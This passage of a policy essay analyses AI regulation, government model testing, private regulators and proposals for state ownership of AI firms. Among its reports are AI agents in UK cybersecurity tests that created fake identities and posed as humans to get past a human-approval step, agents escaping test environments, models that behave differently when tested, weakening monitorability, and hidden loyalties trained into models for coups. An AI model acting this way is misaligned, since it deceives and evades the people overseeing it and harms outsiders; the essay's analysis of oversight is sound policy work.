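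In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Call the developer's level *a* and the final level *b*. Revenue equals *b*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two share revenue equally, their profits are:

developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without regulation, the specialist does best by adding 0.25 to the safety level of whatever it receives. The developer also does best at 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below that level, and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway or leave the market. The specialist then does all the safety work and stops at 0.49, which leaves the product slightly less safe than it was without regulation.

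| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. If the two companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower safety, because it requires the product to be safer than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety.

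In the last row, rules on both companies double the level of safety and raise both profits. The companies couldn't have reached this result by themselves. If the developer built to 0.5 and trusted the specialist to reach 1, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would earn less than it did at the start. The law lets each company rely on the other, so a firm can profit from a rule that also makes the public safer.

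The model also gives developers a commercial reason to prefer rules on particular uses of AI, which several of them have lobbied for. A weak rule on the specialist raises the developer's profit by about 30 per cent. But the model assumes that customers recognise and pay for safety, that companies always obey the law and that nobody outside the sale gets hurt. It shows that a weak rule could backfire, but provides little evidence of how often real ones do.

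### What the laws require

The European Union has ended up regulating developers first. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In Laufer and colleagues' example with several specialists, a rule on the developer alone slightly improved safety in every use, so this is at least the less risky order.

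All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

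California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require the state's approval before a release. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

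New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 instead regulates how employers use AI. They must tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate.

| Law | Whom it binds | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
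| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The fines would affect a large firm very differently. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, like the invented leader in the discussion of Anthropic's framework, earns enough to cover California's $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes. That fine will not stop such a company from rushing, though bad publicity or a lawsuit after a disclosure might. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion. With a one-in-five chance of a fine that large, the expected fine would be $300 million, and a firm that stood to gain more than that from an early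 release would still rush. Withdrawal from the European market is a stronger threat, because if a fifth of the company's revenue came from Europe, three months off the market would cost it $2.5 billion.

The AI Office has so far used only its power to request information. It sent its first binding requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A firm that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

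On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The firms had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't produce a complete record if firms don't notice every incident.

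Critics often say that law is too slow for AI, and the European timetable supports them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only five years later. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, but it requires much less. Legislators can reduce the delay by writing broad duties into law and leaving the technical tests to an agency that can revise them. But this gives officials more discretion, which civil libertarians fear.

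### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute can't block a model, but it tests systems from firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, often with many of the public version's restrictions removed. It gives the developers its results, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

In early August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken harmful actions that nobody had asked for during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, an agent trying to run malicious code on a live website needed a person's approval, so it created fake online identities and posed as a human. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the actions failed and that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". The institute, however, described sustained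 activity against real people and organisations, which its testers had made possible by giving the agents internet access.

Government testing had therefore both exposed a danger and put outsiders at risk. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute could resume most of its testing by 1 October.

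The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers had agreed by then to give it early access. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, and officials can test them in classified facilities. But the agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, so a developer can ignore the centre's findings. Hatheway objects that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

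CAISI is also poorly protected from politics. No statute gave it permanent standing when it signed those agreements. Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. The administration completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a president can influence the testers, they might go easy on firms he favours and treat firms he dislikes harshly. That possibility makes Amodei's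 proposal to let this agency set capability limits look riskier.

Burns's case also shows why governments struggle to acquire expertise. An administration that rejects candidates with ties to AI firms has few qualified people left to choose from. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into industry and that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Money could partly relieve this shortage. Britain's institute has recruited enough specialists to find behaviour that the developers had not anticipated.

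Expertise may have mattered more than legal authority in getting access to models. By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while the British institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model without being ordered to. Since August the AI Office has had the power to evaluate a model when a firm's answers don't satisfy it. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, so it should depend less on the firms' goodwill, but it will still need the firms to hand over the right version of the model and explain how it works.

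### Finding, fixing and preventing

A test can reduce harm only if it finds a problem, someone fixes it, and the problem would otherwise have hurt somebody. There is good evidence that tests find problems, less evidence that the problems get fixed, and almost no evidence that they would otherwise have hurt anyone.

The British institute's discovery in August shows that government testers can find problems, but fixes are harder to trace because developers rarely explain which test led to which change. OpenAI gave an unusually specific account in September 2025, saying that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the computer the agent was working on. British testers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse,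 and OpenAI said it made changes in response. The documented change after the August 2026 tests is to the institute's own procedures. Eastern Eye writes that such findings help developers strengthen their safeguards, but this general statement is weaker evidence than a report of a specific flaw and when it was fixed.

Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had left those flaws in place. Criminals might have exploited them within days, or OpenAI's own staff might have found them first. To show that oversight prevents harm, researchers would have to compare the rate of harmful incidents before and after a rule, or between firms covered by the rule and similar firms outside it. The laws are too recent for this, and new reporting duties will make the early figures misleading. For example, if there were 20 serious incidents in the year before a law and the public heard of 10 per cent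 of them, the recorded total would be 2. If there were 15 the following year and the law made 80 per cent of them public, the recorded total would rise to 12, although the real number had fallen by a quarter.

Tests can also make people too confident. Even if a model passes all 1,000 test runs, its failure rate could be as high as 1 in 333, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but recent models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure can't solve this problem. A court could order a company to reveal a secret sentencing formula, but an inspector with every parameter of a frontier model may still be unable to tell how it will behave. Rost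 compares six systems of AI oversight using one analyst's ratings and offers the resulting pattern only as a hypothesis.

Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests on unreleased models, several of the properties that make this possible appear to be weakening. If so, the same amount of testing will give less assurance each year. A government certificate could then do harm, because a hospital or an army might trust a certified model with work it would not have given an untested one. A tester can limit this danger by stating which behaviours it looked for and how often it expects to miss them.

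### Lessons from aviation

Amodei's template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which works in an industry that has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and pilot training account for part of this, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, so the decline doesn't show how much regulators contributed.

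Specific rules provide better evidence because they connect all three steps. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators found that the pilots had control of the aircraft but didn't realise how close the ground was. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too near the ground, and later records showed that crashes of this kind became much rarer. Some airlines had already begun to install such devices, so the rule helped mainly by making the others do the same.

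American aviation also shows that a government can regulate safety without protecting airlines from competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of regulation that kept newcomers out, controlled routes and fares. Congress began to abolish those controls in 1978 and closed the board in 1985, but the FAA kept certifying aircraft. New airlines entered the market, and fatal accidents kept getting rarer. Some opponents of AI regulation cite the board and some supporters cite the FAA, but the two agencies had different jobs.

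The FAA has also failed badly. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Clark and Hadfield cite the case as a warning about oversight that mixes public and private work. Two of the objections to AI testing also apply to it, since the FAA depended on Boeing's expertise and the certificate reassured airlines that could not check the design themselves.

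The comparison with AI fails in several respects. An aircraft doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected, as an AI model might. Engineers understand why wings produce lift and can calculate the load at which one will break, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a large AI model will act. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while AI firms replace their models within months. Airline passengers are customers who can refuse to fly, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests.

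The most important difference between aviation and AI is that aviation became safe by learning from hundreds of crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. This method can work for AI failures that are frequent and limited, such as agents breaking into companies, but not for an accident from which society doesn't recover. AI regulators could still copy the separation between the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can demand evidence, and can criticise the FAA as well as the airlines. METR had no power to demand evidence after the Hugging Face attack.

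### Private regulators under public control

Clark and Hadfield propose a way around governments' lack of money and expertise. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion on all of science, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. In their "regulatory markets", a government would set a target, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident, license private regulators to achieve it, and require AI firms to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could revoke their licences. This differs from self-regulation because the government decides what counts as safe.

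Firms might hire the most lenient regulator, as they might with the auditors in Anthropic's draft bill. Clark and Hadfield accept that capture and collusion could occur and discuss two bad precedents: the 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies, whose judgements regulators relied on before the 2008 financial crisis. They find more hopeful lessons in private certifiers of medical devices and in the approved regulators that oversee lawyers in the United Kingdom.

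Bova and colleagues examined how a government should pay such regulators. Their model predicts that rewarding regulators for each unsafe firm they catch will fail. Suppose a regulator spends $1 million on good tests and would receive $10 million for each unsafe firm it caught. AI firms see that the tests are good and behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses its $1 million. It would do better not to buy the tests, but then the firms have no reason to behave safely. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A regulator then earns money by deterring firms as well as by catching them.

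But the government can withhold the payment only if it discovers what the regulator missed. It would need its own testers to recheck some of the AI models, so private regulators can extend a public institute's work but can't replace it. The payments also have to be the right size. Larger payments deter more carelessness, but in the model they also slow firms down when the risk is low.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when he was at several research organisations. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and a certified developer couldn't be sued for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Governments could authorise several bodies with different methods. Ball would have these bodies examine whole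 firms rather than single models, for two reasons. Developers now update models almost weekly, and rules based on the size of a training run missed the first reasoning models, even though these were among the most capable.

A firm would benefit from joining if certification cost less than the lawsuits it expected to avoid. A company that expected to pay $100 million for misuse would spend $20 million on a certificate, while one that expected to pay $5 million would stay out. The scheme would therefore attract the firms whose customers are most likely to do harm. That would be useful if the certifier made those firms much safer. Otherwise, victims would lose their right to compensation and get little in return. Ball includes safeguards against lenient certifiers, but because the scheme is voluntary, a firm that dislikes every strict certifier could leave the scheme altogether. The liability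 protection wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out without any customer's involvement.

Ball also has a political reason to avoid a single government regulator. With several certifiers, one official who disliked a firm would find it harder to stop its work, which is a real advantage after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But the government would still decide which certifiers could operate, and a president could threaten to withdraw a certifier's authorisation. Fixed terms for certifiers and a right of appeal to the courts would make that threat less effective.

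## Would state ownership make AI development safer?

An owner can ask to see an AI firm's models and order changes directly, while a regulator has to find out what the firm is doing and then persuade the firm or a judge to change it. In 2026 a senator, the president, a journalist and one of the AI firms suggested that the American public should own part of the industry or take it over. They proposed very different things, and most of them were thinking about money at least as much as safety.

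### What the proposals of 2026 would do

OpenAI proposed a passive share, which brings in money but gives the government no say in running the firm. In April it called for a public wealth fund that "provides every citizen" with a stake, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the firm's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July it was discussing a transfer of 5 per cent of its shares, with other American AI firms giving similar stakes, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion. The model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. If the new fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, OpenAI's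 shares would bring each American about $6 a year.

Trump's officials had discussed such stakes with AI firms in June. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan describes preliminary talks about firms voluntarily giving up shares, and quotes Trump as saying that he and Bernie Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports Vice President Vance's view that Trump prefers "pre-distribution", which usually means giving people assets at the start instead of taxing income and redistributing it later.

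*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a one-off tax that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, so a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill. The tax would apply to any company with $200 million in annual AI sales, and a company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Sanders's office expects the fund's first yearly payment to exceed $1,000 a person.

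In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take AI companies without paying their owners. He says the companies hold a weapon of mass destruction and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them. The Act lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could authorise a purchase, but OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

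A government can also direct firms that stay private. During the Second World War the United States financed synthetic rubber plants and got rival tyre and oil companies to share patents and research. Several governments could also build AI together.

| Form | What the government controls | Proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Passive share | Nothing directly | OpenAI's wealth fund; the administration's talks |
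| Blocking or controlling share | Major company decisions, through votes | Sanders's bill |
| State-directed consortium | Goals and shared resources of private firms | Synthetic rubber in the 1940s |
| Single national project | All frontier development in the country | The project Aschenbrenner expected; Ackerman's seizure, if the state merged the firms |
| International project | A share of joint development, under a treaty | The satellite consortium Intelsat |

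### Votes and share prices

A passive share does almost nothing for safety and may do some harm, because the government loses money when it restrains a firm it partly owns. If a delay to a new model cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a government with a 5 per cent holding would lose $4.3 billion. Under Sanders's bill, a safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10 per cent would reduce each American's payment by about $100 a year, and voters might punish the politicians who proposed it.

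The federal government already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven objects that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". In AI, this conflict of interest could arise within a single department. The Commerce Department arranged the government's purchase of about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and it also houses the centre that tests AI models. If the department bought a stake in OpenAI, it would own part of a company whose models it was testing.

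Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would put any government shares in an AI firm in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and the firm would get no relief from antitrust or liability law. This would reduce the conflict of interest between owning the firm and regulating it or buying from it, but the government would also give up the votes it would need to make the firm more careful.

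Sanders's bill keeps the shareholder votes, and it has a safety advantage that its supporters could emphasize more. Its fund would own half of every large AI company, so it would gain nothing when one of them took customers from another. In the race game described earlier, an owner of half of both firms would want both to be careful, because it would earn 3 if both took care, 2.5 if one rushed and 2 if both did.

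The commission might find this hard to enforce, since shareholders elect a company's directors but rarely vote on whether to release a product. It could also lose votes over time. The fund would have to pay out 5 per cent of its value every year, and many AI companies pay no dividends. If the fund sold shares to raise the money, its 50 per cent stake would fall to about 30 per cent in ten years.

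It is hard to tell how voluntary an offer of shares is. When OpenAI's talks became public, officials had just lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) that Trump was demanding a cut in exchange for not attacking the companies. OpenAI had published its idea for a fund two months before the talks, which suggests it wasn't only responding to pressure. It may have seen shares as a cheap way to avoid stricter regulation, a motive Kalash also describes.

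A government can influence a company without owning any of it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after personal outreach from Trump, who was still only considering a stake in the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

### The case for one national project

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reports. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman added that he didn't know and that such a project didn't seem very likely. The journalist Casey Newton thinks Altman doesn't want nationalisation, at least for now. The remark wasn't plainly self-serving, since Altman would lose a company if AI were nationalised, but it didn't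 commit him to anything.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines whether to merge Western AGI development into a single project. A merger would end the commercial race between American firms, so nobody would have to skip a safety test for fear of losing customers. Forethought expects a smaller gain than this suggests, because teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could restrain several firms without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

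A single project would be easier to protect from theft in some ways, since it would have fewer security systems and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target. Forethought concludes that merging the firms would probably keep out less capable thieves but might not stop China, which would try harder to steal from the merged project.

History gives some reason for caution about government security. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was among the most closely guarded programmes in American history, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union. In 2017, criminals and states used hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency to disable computers around the world. These cases don't show that private firms would do better, and a government could require strong security from several firms without owning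 them.

Supporters also argue, much as the Pentagon did against Anthropic, that voters could hold a public project to account, but voters can only judge what they know about. Harry Truman was vice president for 82 days but received a full account of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died and he became president. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what it was. An AI project kept similarly secret would answer to a handful of officials.

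A state that owned its country's AI development could bargain with other states more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles by treaty because each government owned all the missiles in its arsenal. A president who promised China a six-month pause today would need several companies to agree or Congress to compel them, whereas the president could order a national project to pause.

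### A sharper race between states

A national project might also convince China that it was in a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believed this too, they would have a reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded. The paper also argues that a country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of its AI, and that whoever controlled a system powerful enough to defeat every foreign rival could use it against their own citizens.

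They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In the game between firms, rushing was the better choice whatever the rival did. In an invented example, a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it alone holds back. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. States can therefore escape the race if they can check on each other.

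State ownership has mixed effects on trust in a promise to pause AI development. It lets a government keep the promise, but a secret project makes the promise hard to verify. Forethought points out that combining American firms' computing power might lengthen the country's lead over China and leave more time for safety, unless China merged its own firms in response.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who share Aschenbrenner's premise that AI will bring a decisive military advantage. If AI brings only gradual military advantages, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to build a national project.

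An international project could reduce the rivalry. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea in papers that Forethought describes as closer to work in progress. On a Forethought podcast, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a model based on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members held shares in a commercial service, and the American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the shares. This shows that a dominant country will sometimes join a shared project if it keeps most of the votes.

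China might refuse to join an AI project jointly owned by governments, and the race with China, the most dangerous one, would then continue. If every major power did join, no rival would remain to check the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if progress were fast enough. Peter Thiel's fear of a world state would then apply to a project that governments had created to make AI safer.

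### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who wants to seize power by force has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, even in an established democracy.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. The leaders of an AI project could train a hidden loyalty into its models. Military robots running those models could then pass every inspection and later turn on the government. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and planning to gain power step by step.

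Private firms could also create these dangers, since a chief executive could build a hidden loyalty into a model. But a single state project would make each route easier. It would put the best AI and the armed forces under the same president, and no rival firm would have the expertise or motive to expose a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a country with only one project can't do. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its limits, but a supplier owned by the state couldn't refuse.

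A well-designed project could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and restricting the project's right to lobby or invest in the media. Congress could also require the project to give copies of its models to the legislature and the courts, so that the president would never be the only one with the best AI. But officials could later repeal these rules, whereas separate firms would still exist after a change of policy. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would be harmful on balance, though it is very unsure.

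Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so these two warnings about concentrated power are not independent. Both are also about AI systems that nobody has built. Today's systems can't replace an army, and officers and officials can still refuse orders.

### How much does the answer depend on each risk?

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two main dangers trade off. Suppose with competing firms there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident and a 3 per cent chance that someone uses AI to seize power. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 12.7 per cent. Now suppose a single project reduces the risk of an accident to 6 per cent, because nobody has to rush.

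| Arrangement | Accident | Seized power | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| One project, weak safeguards | 6% | 8% | 13.5% |
| One project, better safeguards | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |

The project is more dangerous than the firms if the chance of a seizure of power rises to 8 per cent, and safer if it rises only to 5 per cent. The two are equally dangerous at about 7.1 per cent. Two people who accept every other figure in the table could therefore disagree about nationalisation because their estimates of this chance differ by a few percentage points.

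Hardly any data could settle that estimate. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, about half of them successful. All the plotters needed human supporters, and few acted in a rich democracy. The figures show that people do try to seize power when they think they can, but we can't infer from them how often someone would try with an army of machines.

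The accident figures are guesses as well. If the project didn't slow down, perhaps because of a race with China, the risk of an accident would stay at 10 per cent, and any increase in the risk of someone seizing power would make the project more dangerous than the firms.

The calculation also counts a dictatorship as equal to a catastrophic accident. Someone who thought it half as bad would prefer the project even with weak safeguards, because its weighted risks would total 10 points, against 11.5 for the firms. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction would keep the table as it is.

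### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has once before made a single agency both the owner of a dangerous new technology and the overseer of its safety. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories and built the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it.

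The US Atomic Energy Commission often put its programmes before the public's interests. In April 1947 one of its officials ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In December 1949 its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine to test equipment for detecting Soviet plants. People living downwind learned of the release in 1986. From 1951 the commission exploded nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada and told nearby residents they were in no danger. Congress apologised to them in 1990 and offered compensation to those who had developed certain cancers.

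The commission's regulation of power stations suffered from the same conflict of interest. By the early 1970s, some scientists in its own laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would prevent a meltdown. At hearings that began in 1972, several testified that the commission had discouraged them from raising these doubts. Critics inside and outside Congress concluded that an agency responsible for the industry's growth could not also judge its safety.

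Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and a separate agency took over research and weapons, so the people who judged a reactor no longer had the job of promoting it. Congress split the commission partly because promotion conflicted with regulation, and partly because the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy after the 1973 oil embargo. The split didn't make reactors perfectly safe, and one at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979 under the new regulator.

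The record also includes a large success. No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and elected civilians kept control of the weapons. But the conventional explosives in some bombs have gone off in accidents, as in 1966, when two bombs fell near the Spanish village of Palomares and scattered plutonium. Luck helped prevent anything worse. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch probably prevented a nuclear explosion.

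The commission's history is most relevant to proposals that give one body both financial and safety duties. Under Sanders's summary, the AI commissioners would have to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", which would conflict whenever a safety measure was expensive. Congress could avoid this by letting the fund hold the shares and giving an agency that owned none the power to block a model.

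The 1974 reform left out the weapons plants, which a national AI project would resemble more than a power station. The agency that took over the plants, and later the Department of Energy, continued to supervise its own safety there. In 1988 Congress set up an outside board to examine the plants, but the board can only make recommendations. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government weapons plant in Colorado, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Congress would have a better chance of getting independent inspectors into an AI project if it gave them access in the law that created the project, before there were secrets to protect.
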